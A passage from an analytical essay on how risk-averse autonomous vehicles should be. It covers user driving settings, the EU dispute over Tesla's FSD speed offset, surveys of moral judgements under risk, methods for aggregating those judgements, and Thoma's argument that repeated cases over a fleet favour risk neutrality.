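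A likely reason is that the threshold applies only to the current danger. Accelerating can look safe now and still leave the car too close or too fast two seconds later, when the score passes 0.75 and fewer safe responses are left. To prevent this, the system would also have to limit the danger that a choice is likely to cause later.

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let the user influence the safety margin itself. They recorded 30 people driving through 20 scenarios in a simulator and trained a model to imitate each person's habits. The passenger can also give an instruction such as "I'm in a rush". During training, the instruction changes both the time to collision that counts as safe and the rewards for safety, speed and comfort. A language model proposes these values within upper bounds set for each style, and human experts review them.

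In a standard set of simulated routes, the car succeeded on 71.6% of routes with conservative instructions and 67.4% with aggressive ones. The aggressive instructions raised its average speed from 6.2 to 7.7 metres per second. In a comparison version, instructions could change the thresholds but not the weights on safety, speed and comfort. That version succeeded on about 71% of routes whatever the instruction, so most of the difference in success rate seems to come from the weights. A regulator who limited only the time-to-collision threshold might miss the more important control.

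How much an aggressive instruction lowered the driving score also depended on the driver the car was imitating. In emergency-braking tests, the score fell from 95 to 84 for a car imitating one fast driver, but only from 99 to 97 for a car imitating a cautious one. These results come from a few test routes per driver, but they suggest that two settings may be too risky together even if each is acceptable alone.

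| System | What the user can change | What limits the user | Bolder compared with more cautious driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | weights on speed, smoothness and motion sickness | fixed weight on collision risk; safety override | closest time to collision: 2.6 against 4.1 seconds; no crashes |
| Chen and colleagues | driving style at low risk | preferences stop at a risk score of 0.75 | drives without a crash: 80% against 100% |
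| Wang and colleagues | weights and safety thresholds, including time to collision | upper bounds for each style; expert review | successful routes: 67.4% against 71.6% |

In all three systems, the user changes how much collision risk the car accepts in return for speed or comfort. None of them has a control for risk attitude, and neither does the ethical knob. In Thoma's example, an owner who wants the car to stay in its lane could choose the slowest, smoothest setting, and the car might still leave the lane.

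### Tesla's speed settings

Tesla lets drivers choose between faster and slower driving styles. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. In the United States, the system has five modes called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Just Auto reports that they range from driving below the speed limit to exceeding it aggressively. In October 2025, the US regulator NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max.

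A company can release driver-assistance software in the United States without approval from any authority, but in Europe a national authority must first test and approve each version. The Dutch vehicle authority gave Tesla's system its first European approval on 10 April 2026. The European version lacks the five modes but has "Speed Offset", which lets the driver choose a speed above the posted limit, and "Contextual Max Speed", which lets the car adapt its speed to surrounding traffic.

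Tesla gave its reason for the second function in *Article 39*, its published case for an exemption from the usual European rules. It asked that the car be allowed to drive at a speed appropriate to the surrounding traffic, even above the detected limit. The argument has some merit on a motorway, where a much slower car forces others to brake or overtake. It is weaker on a street where traffic is too fast for people to cross safely. The function also takes the choice of speed away from both the owner and the regulator, because the car's speed depends on how fast other people drive.

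The Dutch authority, RDW, said it had examined and tested Tesla's FSD Supervised for more than a year and a half, on its test track and on public roads. It considers that correct use of the system improves road safety, and stresses that the car is not self-driving. In June, RDW added in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that its staff had checked Tesla's data independently and had not relied on it alone. Electrek (2026) noted that BMW and Ford already had European approvals for hands-off driving systems.

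By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads with the software "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW figures in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. This is some evidence about common, minor crashes, but almost none about deaths. If ordinary drivers had one fatal crash every 200 million kilometres, they would average about 0.12 fatal crashes over 24 million kilometres, so even a system twice as dangerous would probably have had none.

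### The dispute over the speed margin

The Speed Offset in Tesla's FSD originally went up to 50% above the speed limit. In a letter dated 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended that the EU reject the system unless Tesla removed the function. According to GoAuto's *Sweden opposes Tesla FSD technology* (2026), the agency's reason was that allowing automated systems to break speed limits could undermine both road safety and the laws on vehicle automation.

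Other authorities cited the driver's responsibility as a reason for approval. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns* reports that Denmark's road authority said drivers are fully responsible for obeying speed limits when they use the system. An Estonian official gave the same reason despite concerns about speeding. Tesla's manual similarly tells drivers not to rely only on the system for speed limits and to drive at a safe speed for the conditions (Claims Journal, 2026).

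Estonia and Denmark focused on the individual driver, who chooses a speed and answers for it much as drivers always have, while Sweden considered the effects of legally allowing a whole class of machines to exceed the limit. Holding the driver responsible determines who pays the fine, but it does nothing to reduce the harm to a pedestrian hit at the higher speed. A manufacturer that builds a speeding control into tens of thousands of cars also has a different role from one whose customers press the accelerator themselves.

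Germany made its support conditional on Tesla reducing the margin and dropping the name "Full Self-Driving", which Germany considered misleading. On 3 November, RDW confirmed that the maximum margin would fall from 50% to 10%, according to the Romanian news report *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa. Ce restricții apar*. The margin also resets to zero each time the car starts. RDW announced that it had approved the changes and the system's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

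| Speed limit | Highest setting before | Highest setting now |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 150 km/h | 110 km/h |

The change makes a large difference to anyone the car hits. If we measure severity by the square of the impact speed, as in the earlier example of a car approaching pedestrians, a collision at 45 km/h is 2.25 times as severe as one at 30 km/h, while one at 33 km/h is 1.21 times as severe. A faster car also has less time to stop, so it is more likely to hit someone.

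The reset also matters because drivers must now choose to exceed the legal limit on each trip. Previously, an owner could set a high margin once, and every later trip would start from that setting. Now each trip starts at the legal limit unless the driver changes it.

In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (September 2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, asked the European Commission and EU governments to reject both speed functions. The Finnish regulator Traficom also says that Contextual Max Speed departs from current legislation. The November cut reduced the margin that drivers can choose, but a 10% margin still lets the car exceed the speed limit, which is ETSC's basic complaint.

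ETSC also wrote to ministers in June that independent research had found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. It pointed out that US authorities were investigating the American version of the software over red-light violations. The American and European versions differ, so the American record doesn't establish how the European one performs. But RDW has not published its test criteria or results, so it is hard for outsiders to judge the European version.

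ETSC's remaining objection is to the procedure. Tesla's approval uses an exemption for new technology that existing rules don't fully cover, and a committee of national experts decides on it behind closed doors. If the committee approves the system for the whole EU, the Commission must propose changes to the international rules on driver assistance. ETSC argues in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that a vote on one company's product would in effect set policy for the whole industry, with no formal chance for outsiders to comment.

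### The vote in December

The committee may vote on 15 December 2026 (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). It discussed the system in June and October without voting. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) lists 11 countries that have recognised the Dutch approval, including Italy, Belgium, Denmark and Finland. Recognising the approval doesn't commit a country to vote for it, as Finland's regulator has said publicly. Germany has said it will support approval, while France has said it won't authorise the system as it stands. Even if the Netherlands, Germany and all 11 others vote in favour, they will be two countries short of the number needed and represent a little under half of the EU's population.

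Approval still looks more likely than not if the vote goes ahead. ETSC knows of no case in which the committee has rejected a proposal under this exemption, and says the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority. If the committee votes no, the Dutch authority must withdraw its approval within six months, and the national approvals based on it would end too. More than 70,000 drivers in the first five countries were using the system by 1 September, according to Tesla figures cited by ETSC.

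### A personal choice within a common limit

In Tesla's European system and the three research planners, the user chooses within a range whose limits somebody else sets. This arrangement fits the argument that reasonable people may differ about risk but that some attitudes are unreasonable. It also lets governments narrow the range as evidence comes in, as the Dutch authority did in November, without removing the choice.

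Limiting a setting doesn't limit the risk it creates. Alice's car came closer to other vehicles even though no passenger could change the weight on collisions. A 10% margin adds little danger on an empty motorway and much more outside a school. A regulator could instead limit the risk, for instance by letting owners choose any driving style as long as the planner's estimated risk to each third party stays below a fixed maximum. That would protect third parties more directly, but checking a risk estimate requires testing the software's predictions, whereas an inspector can check a speed setting in seconds.

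Someone would also have to justify the maximum. Tesla negotiated the 10% figure with governments that could withhold their votes. Nobody involved has published a calculation of how many more injuries it would cause across all the cars that use it, or a survey of how much more risk pedestrians would accept.

A speed limit also does not determine what the car does in an emergency. Two owners who choose the same margin will approach the stumbling pedestrian at the same speed, and unless they take over in time, the software will have to choose a lane.

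## Taking the risk attitude from typical human moral judgements

Under a typical-judgement policy, a regulator asks the public which lane the car should take, and every car follows the typical answer. Thoma expects such a policy to make machines risk averse in some cases. Researchers have asked thousands of people about risky driving choices, and the answers often depart from simple safety rules. But caution about the number of deaths explains few of these departures.

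### From survey answers to a setting

The regulator has to define a kind of case, collect people's considered judgements about it, combine those judgements, find the risk attitude that fits them best, and require that attitude in every machine.

In the lane case, the answer "stay in lane" shows only that a person is somewhere on the cautious side of a threshold, so the survey has to vary the numbers to find out where. It could keep the pedestrian's risk at 0.3% and gradually lower the chance of the crash that kills two people until the person agrees to change lanes. A risk-neutral person agrees once that chance falls below 0.15%, because a 0.15% chance of two deaths gives the same average number of deaths as a 0.3% chance of one. Someone who holds out until 0.1% treats a crash that kills two as three times as bad as a crash that kills one. On the curved scale, where the badness of n deaths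 is n^b, this person's b is about 1.58.

The regulator then reduces everyone's values of b to one number. This calculation assumes that people hold out only because they are cautious, which the surveys give reason to doubt.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million judgements from 233 countries and territories, but none were about risk. Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw 13 unavoidable crashes and chose who should survive each one. The crashes varied in nine respects, including the number of victims, their age, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. Worldwide, people most strongly favoured saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three clusters, which differed mainly in how strong these preferences were.

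Every outcome was certain, so the regulator could not derive a value for b from these answers, however many there were. A later article by Awad and colleagues, *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, discusses scenarios with the same limitation.

### Surveys that vary the risk

Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, studied a choice similar to the lane case in two experiments with 1,638 people in total. In the first, a car had to either stay in its lane or swerve, and could hit another road user either way. Participants' judgements varied considerably with the collision probabilities when they knew them, and less when they didn't. Meder and colleagues concluded that people regard staying in lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even when it doesn't minimise the expected loss.

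People in this study therefore departed from minimising expected harm, but a preference for the default is different from risk aversion. In Thoma's lane case, staying in the lane is both the default and the cautious choice. If most people chose to stay, the regulator could easily mistake a dislike of swerving for risk aversion.

A mirrored version of the case would separate the two. In it, the two people are in front of the car and the single pedestrian is beside the other lane, so staying carries the small chance of two deaths and changing lanes carries the 0.3% chance of one. A cautious person with b at 1.58 wants the car to change lanes once the chance of two deaths exceeds 0.1%. A risk-neutral person who counts any harm from changing lanes as one and a half times as bad has the same 0.1% threshold in the original version, but in the mirrored version wants the car to stay in lane until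 the chance of two deaths reaches 0.225%. A survey that used only the original version would assign both people the same risk attitude, which would be wrong for one of them.

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, directly compared certain and uncertain outcomes. Each of their 1,011 American participants judged one dilemma. In the standard version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it, which kills one. Of those who saw this version, 92% would sacrifice the one. That share fell gradually as the five people's chance of escape rose, reaching 49% when they had an 80% chance of escaping.

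At that point, one track means one certain death and the other a 20% chance of five deaths, so both average one death. Generally risk-averse people would have preferred the certain death, but participants split almost evenly. In the other trolley versions, the track with five people had both the higher expected death toll and the worse possible outcome, so risk-averse and risk-neutral people would have given the same answer. Only the 80% version could therefore reveal risk aversion, and no clear majority showed any. Some participants may also have objected to diverting the trolley, which would hide risk aversion in a few of them.

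In another part of the study, an empty self-driving car approached a narrow stretch of road with five road workers on one side and a single worker on the other. The chance of an accident was 1% for the single worker and ranged from 1% down to 0.2% for the group. At 0.2%, the average harm is equal on both sides, so this version could also reveal risk aversion. The pattern of answers was almost the same as with the trolley, although the probabilities were far smaller.

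This affects which formula to fit. Under the risk function p^k with k = 2, one certain death scores 1 and a 20% chance of five deaths scores 1.8, which gives a clear reason to sacrifice the single person. At a hundredth of those probabilities, both options score about 0.020, so that reason almost disappears. If many participants had thought this way, their answers should have changed between the trolley case and the road case. A curved scale fits the results better because it responds only to the ratio between the two probabilities. The comparison is rough, since the two stories differed in more than their numbers.

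Self-protection complicates any survey in which participants imagine being in the car. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked Americans to imagine being the driver of a car that meets five pedestrians in a tunnel, and to program it either to drive on towards them or to swerve into the wall and endanger the driver. In the first experiment, which had 94 participants, the driver and the pedestrians faced the same risk of serious injury, set at five levels from 10% to 90%. Participants became less willing to swerve as the risk rose.

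Risk aversion about the number of injuries can't explain why some participants drove on. If everyone counts equally and the probabilities are the same, endangering five people is worse than endangering one under every formula for risk aversion. Participants who drove on must have given extra weight to their own safety or followed some rule unrelated to the number of people endangered.

In a second experiment, with 276 people, the two risks varied separately, and both affected judgements. In a third, 111 people said how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before the car should swerve. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it. A risk-neutral person who counted the driver and the five pedestrians equally would swerve once the pedestrians' risk exceeded a fifth of the driver's, so a threshold below the driver's risk can still reflect considerable self-protection.

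Krügel and Uhl found a different pattern in ordinary traffic. They showed each of 1,807 Germans a self-driving car between two other vehicles and let them move it left or right in 99 steps. Red bars showed the small risk of hitting each vehicle, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position minimised the total chance of a collision, and participants put the self-driving car almost exactly there when each neighbouring car held one person. When one car held more people, they moved the self-driving car away from it and accepted a higher overall chance of a crash. According to the fitted trend, participants moved an empty self-driving car about nine steps further away when the fuller car held five passengers instead of one.

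The participants understood that they were giving up some safety. In a follow-up with about 100 of them, 92% correctly said the middle was the safest place for the self-driving car.

We have to infer participants' risk attitude from how far they moved the slider, because even a risk-neutral person would join them in rejecting the rule of simply avoiding collisions, since hitting the fuller car would kill more people. Suppose the risk of hitting a car rises by a constant percentage with each step towards it. A shift of nine steps is then right both for a risk-neutral person who thinks the rise is about 10% a step and for a cautious person (b = 2) who thinks it is about 20%. We can't distinguish these two people by their slider positions unless the survey also measures how steep they think the rise is.

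The largest study has the same ambiguity. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity rather than simply minimising the probability. Preferences were very similar across cultures, more so than in the Moral Machine. A regulator could reasonably conclude that people want cars to take the number of potential victims into account. It is still unclear how much caution they want beyond that, because a risk-neutral planner also weighs probability against severity.

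The most direct test of risk attitudes towards lives is in Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*. Some participants read about a ship's captain who finds 50 people stranded on an island. The captain can choose a rescue with a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody, or one that certainly saves 45, chosen by lottery. In a second version, the options were a 10% chance of saving everyone or the certainty of saving five. Other participants judged a bystander's choice during a toxic gas leak, with the same numbers. All participants said whether the captain or bystander must choose the gamble, must choose the sure option, or may choose either.

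Yeo's design avoids two problems in Thoma's rescue case. Both options save the same number of people on average, so the expected number of lives saved can't explain a strict preference for the sure option. The lottery also gives everyone the same chance of survival under both options, so nobody has a stronger individual claim to rescue. Risk aversion was the least popular answer in both the ship and the gas cases. But only 201 of 400 recruits passed an attention check, and the weak tendency away from risk aversion could be due to chance. The study gives stronger evidence that people disagree widely, with many choosing each of the three answers.

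These results count against assuming that the typical judgement is cautious. They don't refute Thoma's claim that choosing the sure rescue is permissible, because someone who thinks the captain may choose either option could agree with her.

### How narrowly to define a kind of case

A regulator has to decide how to group people's answers. The lane case could count as "a pedestrian near the road", "staying or swerving", or "a more likely small loss or a less likely large one", and people may judge these categories differently.

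Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, found large effects of context in a representative survey of 1,317 people. The average respondent would sacrifice a first pedestrian only if this saved between two and six passengers, despite valuing an additional passenger and an additional pedestrian equally. Answers also depended on people's ages and on whether they had followed social norms. A regulator who ignored these features when estimating b would mix reactions to them into the estimate.

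People's risk attitudes can change with the scenario even when the numbers stay the same. In a further study, Yeo asked about an unconscious stranger who could receive either an antidote with a 90% chance of giving ten more years of life or one that was certain to give nine. Participants divided about evenly between caution, neutrality and risk seeking. When the same probabilities and years described the effects of a toxic gas on one person, significantly more participants were risk neutral. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since each question had fewer than 100 usable answers. Still, a regulator would have to decide whether a car that endangers someone is more like the antidote case or the gas case.

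Another problem with broad categories is that the result depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 70% of people want the car to stay in lane when the pedestrian is on the pavement, and 30% when the pedestrian is jaywalking. If three quarters of the questions describe the pavement, 60% of all answers favour staying. If three quarters describe jaywalking, only 40% do, so the majority reverses even though nobody has changed their mind. The regulator could match the mix to real traffic, but then answers about the more common situation would determine the policy for the rarer one too.

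Narrow categories avoid this mixing but require many more surveys, with fewer answers for each. The situation may also change category in the middle of a manoeuvre. If the car applied different risk attitudes to a pedestrian who stumbles and one who steps out deliberately, a slight change in the planner's estimate of what the pedestrian is doing could make the car reverse its decision halfway through a lane change. One attitude for all driving would be steadier, but it might match people's judgements in very few cases.

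### Mean, median and majority

Even if the regulator has settled on a category and measured everyone's attitude correctly, the method of combining the results can change what the cars do. For example, an invented population of 100 people might include 45 who are risk neutral (b = 1), 15 who are slightly cautious (b = 1.3) and 40 who are very cautious (b = 3).

The table applies three summaries to Thoma's lane case and to a variant of it. The variant lowers the pedestrian's risk from 0.3% to 0.22% and leaves the 0.1% chance of two deaths unchanged.

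| Summary of the invented population | b | Lane case, pedestrian's risk 0.3% | Lane case, pedestrian's risk 0.22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common attitude | 1 | change lanes | change lanes |
| Median | 1.3 | change lanes | stay |
| Mean | about 1.85 | stay | stay |

If the regulator uses the mean, the cars stay in their lane in the original case, although 60 of the 100 people want them to change lanes. The very cautious minority determines this result because its members' values of b are so far from everyone else's. The mean also depends on the units. If the regulator instead averages 2^b, which is how many times worse two deaths are than one, the result corresponds to a b of about 2.16. The median person is the same in either unit, and in this example the median agrees with a majority vote on each case. The median is the better choice if the regulator must use a single number, though it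 ignores how strongly people differ.

A regulator might prefer to skip the formula and program the majority's answer to each comparison. Majorities can contradict one another, however. Suppose the car could also brake hard, and three equal groups rank the options as follows:

- staying, changing lanes, braking
- changing lanes, braking, staying
- braking, staying, changing lanes

Two thirds of people prefer staying to changing lanes, two thirds prefer changing lanes to braking, and two thirds prefer braking to staying. Majority votes therefore give the planner no best option, a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. A fitted risk attitude always ranks the options consistently, but only by overriding at least one of these majorities.

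### Hasty and mistaken answers

Thoma's standard is the considered judgement people would reach with time to reflect. The surveys fall some way short of that. Krügel and Uhl's German participants took a median of four and a half minutes to complete the whole questionnaire, including the instructions and questions about themselves. Half of the recruits in Yeo's main study failed a check on whether they had read carefully.

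Answers also depend on how the survey presents the case. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed people traffic dilemmas as either plain drawings or 3D animations. People who saw the animations gave more weight to physical harm and vulnerability, and less to preserving the car. Animations are closer to real traffic, but they may also provoke emotions that interfere with reflection, so it isn't clear which format produces more considered answers.

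Wording can matter as much. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people's preferences between medical programmes changed when the question gave the number of deaths instead of the number of lives saved. Yeo cites later work by David Mandel, who found that the effect disappeared when the question stated everyone's fate, as in "400 are saved, 200 die". A regulator can word its questions this way at no extra cost.

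People's judgements also depend on what they think others chose. In the fourth of de Melo and colleagues' experiments, 200 people first learned what earlier participants had supposedly chosen. Some read that 55% to 85% had swerved to protect the pedestrians, depending on the risk, and others read that 5% to 35% had. The first group swerved more often. Once cars follow a published typical judgement, later surveys may therefore partly measure the policy's effect on people's answers. People may also revise their views once they have used self-driving cars, as Krügel notes in a review of the philosophical criticism.

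A common moral judgement can be mistaken even when people reach it carefully. FitzGeorge-Balfour (2018), in *Should ethics or human intuition drive the moral judgments of driverless cars?*, reported that people facing driving dilemmas took victims' ages into account and swerved onto pavements to save more lives. Both responses can conflict with official guidelines. The philosopher Björn Lundgren raises the worse possibility that some popular preferences are racist. A regulator who rejects such preferences is relying on a moral standard that didn't come from surveying people's judgements.

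Risk attitudes are harder to screen, because philosophers disagree about which ones are correct. Yeo argues that rejecting people's judgements for not being cautious enough assumes the point in dispute. A fairer test is whether the judgements are consistent. With money, people will pay only about $63 for a 90% chance of $100 but as much as $10 for a 5% chance, so they are cautious about likely gains and bold about unlikely ones. Hardly any moral argument for caution would justify such a reversal. Yeo compared judgements about lives in the 90% and 10% versions and found no evidence of a similar pattern.

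That is mildly reassuring for a rescue service, whose choices may involve probabilities in this range. It gives little reassurance about cars, because the chances in the lane case are tens of times smaller than 10%, and Yeo explicitly leaves open whether judgements about very small probabilities are reliable.

### The people who disagree

When opinion divides as it did in the trolley study, a policy based on the typical judgement lets 51% of people decide for everyone. People who disagree can't opt out, as they could with a user setting, and they may be the pedestrians put at risk by the cars.

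How bad it is to overrule people depends on what they believe, and surveys with only two possible answers don't show this. Many of Yeo's participants thought the captain could permissibly choose either rescue, so they would have no complaint about either policy when the averages are equal. A regulator who asks what people would tolerate, as well as what they prefer, might find a risk attitude that few reject even though no majority ranks it first. Buchak's cautious default is meant to achieve something similar, but Yeo's results give some reason to check whether people object more to boldness than to caution.

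### Using the judgements as evidence

A regulator can use the survey without letting it decide the policy. Yeo treats judgements about cases as evidence about the right risk attitude, and other arguments can outweigh that evidence. Paulo and Möck (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, similarly defend a place for empirical moral philosophy in regulating self-driving cars. If most people want a car to give a fuller vehicle more room, a designer who ignores the number of passengers needs a good reason. This use of the surveys is more defensible, but someone else then has to make the final decision and justify it. Sven Nyholm's objection to polling, that ethics requires arguments for and against each option as well as preferences, is much weaker against this use.

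Krügel and Uhl make a stronger case for following the public. On a contractual view of ethics, imposing a risk is justified only if the people affected agree to it. Krügel and Uhl suggest that an algorithm trained on a representative sample's judgements could count as a form of agreement. People also give these judgements before they know what position they will be in. A human driver may believe in leaving cyclists plenty of room and still squeeze past one when late for work, but a self-driving car can follow that principle even when its passenger is in a hurry.

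This argument supports asking people in advance, but the average answer in a sample doesn't show that each person at risk consented. Someone who rejected the typical attitude has agreed to it only if they accepted the procedure for choosing it. Krügel and Uhl mention a popular vote as one possibility. A vote would at least give people in the minority a chance to campaign for their view, which an online survey does not.

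Acting as people expect may also make a machine easier to accept after something goes wrong. In Meder and colleagues' second experiment, participants learned that the car had hit someone. This lowered their opinion of swerving more than their opinion of staying in lane. Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer, in *Moral Hindsight*, also found that people's moral judgements differed depending on whether they already knew the outcome. A manufacturer that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to keep its cars in lane. A regulator should be warier of that reason, because the people who would have survived under a policy of swerving are never identified and can't complain.

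To avoid hasty answers, a regulator could let people deliberate before they vote. It could gather a representative group for several days, explain the probabilities, present the arguments for caution and neutrality, include mirrored cases, and let participants change their answers. Their final answers would be much closer to considered judgements than those from a four-minute survey, although whoever writes the briefing would have some influence over the result.

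Participants would presumably want that briefing to tell them that their answer will govern every car running the software, but this information could change what they are judging. Naming a different decision-maker may not affect them much. In an exploratory comparison, de Melo and colleagues found no significant difference between people who programmed the car as its owner and people who did so as its manufacturer. But a participant who works out the expected deaths over 100,000 lane cases is no longer judging the lane case as a single event. Leaving the information out would make the judgement poorly informed, but including it may lead the group to choose an aggregate policy.

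## From one decision to the whole fleet

Anyone who multiplies the lane case by 100,000 is looking at it as a designer or regulator would. Thoma argues that caution can be reasonable for a driver, who may meet such a case only once, and unreasonable for the designer, even though the probabilities are the same and both value all lives equally.

### The aggregation argument

Her argument has four premises:

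1. A designer or regulator settles many similar cases with one instruction.
2. They should judge that instruction by its total results over all those cases.
3. The cases are independent, so the option with the better average is almost certain to produce the better total.
4. It is unreasonable to give up an almost certainly better total because of a very small chance that it will turn out worse.

If all four conditions hold, the machine should be risk neutral in each case. "Independent" means the result of one case has no bearing on the result of another.

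Thoma imagines a regulator who must make the same choice in 100 rescue cases at once. Always going to Accident 1 saves 100 people. Always going to Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and it saves fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds 33 times or fewer. The chance of that is about 0.04%, the same as getting at most 33 heads in 100 coin tosses. Even then the shortfall would probably be small, since the chance of saving fewer than 90 people is about one in 60,000.

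Thoma imagines the lane case repeated 100,000 times. On average, 300 people die if the cars stay in lane and 200 die if they change lanes. She puts the chance of fewer than 250 deaths at under 0.1% if the cars stay, and the chance of more than 250 at about 0.7% if they change. The first figure should be about 0.14%, but this doesn't affect the argument. The chance that changing lanes would lead to more deaths than staying is about one in 10,000.

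Repetition has this effect because the gap between the two averages grows in proportion to the number of cases, while the typical random deviation grows only with its square root. With 100 times as many cases, the gap is 100 times as large and the deviation only 10 times. The number of cases needed depends on how large the gap was to begin with:

| Choice | Cases | Average result of the cautious option | Average result of the other option | Chance that the other option does worse |
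|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, 50% chance | 1 | 1 saved | 1.5 saved | 50% |
| Rescue, 50% chance | 10 | 10 saved | 15 saved | 17% |
| Rescue, 50% chance | 100 | 100 saved | 150 saved | 0.04% |
| Rescue, 34% chance | 100 | 100 saved | 102 saved | 46% |
| Rescue, 34% chance | 10,000 | 10,000 saved | 10,200 saved | 8% |
| Lane | 1,000 | 3 deaths | 2 deaths | 27% |
| Lane | 10,000 | 30 deaths | 20 deaths | 11% |
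| Lane | 100,000 | 300 deaths | 200 deaths | 0.01% |

The argument is therefore weakest in the 34% version of the rescue case, where caution seemed most clearly permissible. The policy would have to cover about 27,000 rescues to bring the chance of a worse total below 1%, which would take more than 500 years for a service that faced the choice once a week. But a cautious service would save only two fewer lives per hundred cases on average.

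### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The rescue case has the same structure, because going to Accident 2 instead of Accident 1 saves either two more people or one fewer, with equal probability. The colleague would lose money over 100 bets only if he won 33 or fewer, so his chance of an overall loss is also about 0.04%.

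Samuelson thought this was a mistake for anyone who maximises expected utility. Suppose the colleague has agreed to 100 bets and finished 99. The last one is a single bet, and he refuses single bets, so he would rather have agreed to 99. By the same reasoning, he would prefer 98 bets to 99, and so on down to none.

Samuelson also warned against looking only at the chance of coming out ahead. Someone who always chose the option more likely to leave them better off would accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million. Their preferences could also be circular, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Thoma's fourth premise therefore can't rest only on a high probability of a better total, because it also matters how bad the unlikely result would be. Her rescue case passes this further test because a large shortfall is so improbable.

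Samuelson's proof assumes that the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had already won or lost. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) showed that people who maximise expected utility can, and often do, accept a long series of good bets. Suppose a regulator's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. For a single rescue, Accident 2 has an expected utility of 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87, and Accident 1 has a utility of 1, so the regulator chooses the sure rescue. If the policy covers two rescues, Accident 2 has an expected utility of 0.5 × √3 + 0.25 × √6, or about 1.48, and Accident 1 has √2, or about 1.41, so the same regulator chooses the gamble.

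More bets are not always more attractive, though. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, considers people who mind a given bet less as they get richer. In one example, someone needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets but $1,103 to accept eleven. Losing all eleven would cost $1,100 and leave that person with $3. A regulator counting lives saved has no such wealth to lose, so this obstacle doesn't apply to the rescue case.

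Buchak's risk-weighted formula produces the colleague's pattern more directly. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), Thoma shows that with r(p) = p², someone who values every dollar equally would refuse one of Samuelson's bets but accept three or more. A regulator with the same risk function would choose the sure rescue if the policy covered one or two cases and the gamble if it covered three. Over 100 cases, this regulator would value the gamble as much as about 142 certain rescues. In the 34% version, the regulator would switch to the gamble only at about 1,600 cases.

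Wilkinson points out in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that repetition doesn't change the choice of someone with an exponential utility function, because their willingness to gamble doesn't depend on how much they have already gained. A regulator with this kind of function would prefer the sure rescue in the original case only if each further life saved added less than about 62% as much utility as the one before. The tenth life would then add only about 1% as much as the first, and few people would defend a public policy on that basis.

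The colleague held both attitudes himself, but in Thoma's cases they belong to different people. The driver or dispatcher never chooses for the whole fleet, and the designer never chooses for a single emergency, so neither has inconsistent preferences. Thoma therefore doesn't need to settle whether the colleague was irrational. But this doesn't tell us whose attitude to program into the car.

### When machines share an error

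Independence is a doubtful assumption for machines that run the same software. Two copies of a program will make the same mistake in similar accidents, which two human dispatchers may misjudge in different ways. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* gives the extreme case. If one coin toss settled all 100 of the colleague's bets, he would either win $20,000 or lose $10,000, and nobody who refused the single bet would accept the combined one.

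Most shared errors would produce something less extreme. Correlation measures how closely results move together. It is 0 if the rescues are independent and 1 if they all succeed or all fail. For n rescues, each with a probability p of success and a correlation ρ with every other, the variance of the number of successes is:

Variance = n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a result typically falls from the average. For 100 independent rescues with a 50% chance of success, the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5 successes, or 15 lives. If the correlation is 0.1, the variance is 25 × 10.9 = 272.5, and the standard deviation rises to 16.5 successes, or about 50 lives. The average is still 150 lives, but if the totals roughly follow a bell curve, the chance of saving fewer than 100 people is now about one in six.

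| Correlation between rescues | Standard deviation of lives saved | Chance of saving fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 21 | about 1% |
| 0.1 | 50 | about 16% |
| 1 | 150 | 50% |

With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the success rate never falls below about 16 percentage points, however many cases are added. The chance that the gamble does worse therefore stays at about one in seven, even over a million rescues.

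A correlation of 0.1 could come from an ordinary gap in knowledge. For example, the true chance of success at Accident 2 might be either 34% or 66%, the same for every rescue, and the designer has no idea which. The results would then cluster around two totals instead of one, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 people would be about 23%, somewhat higher than the bell-curve estimate.

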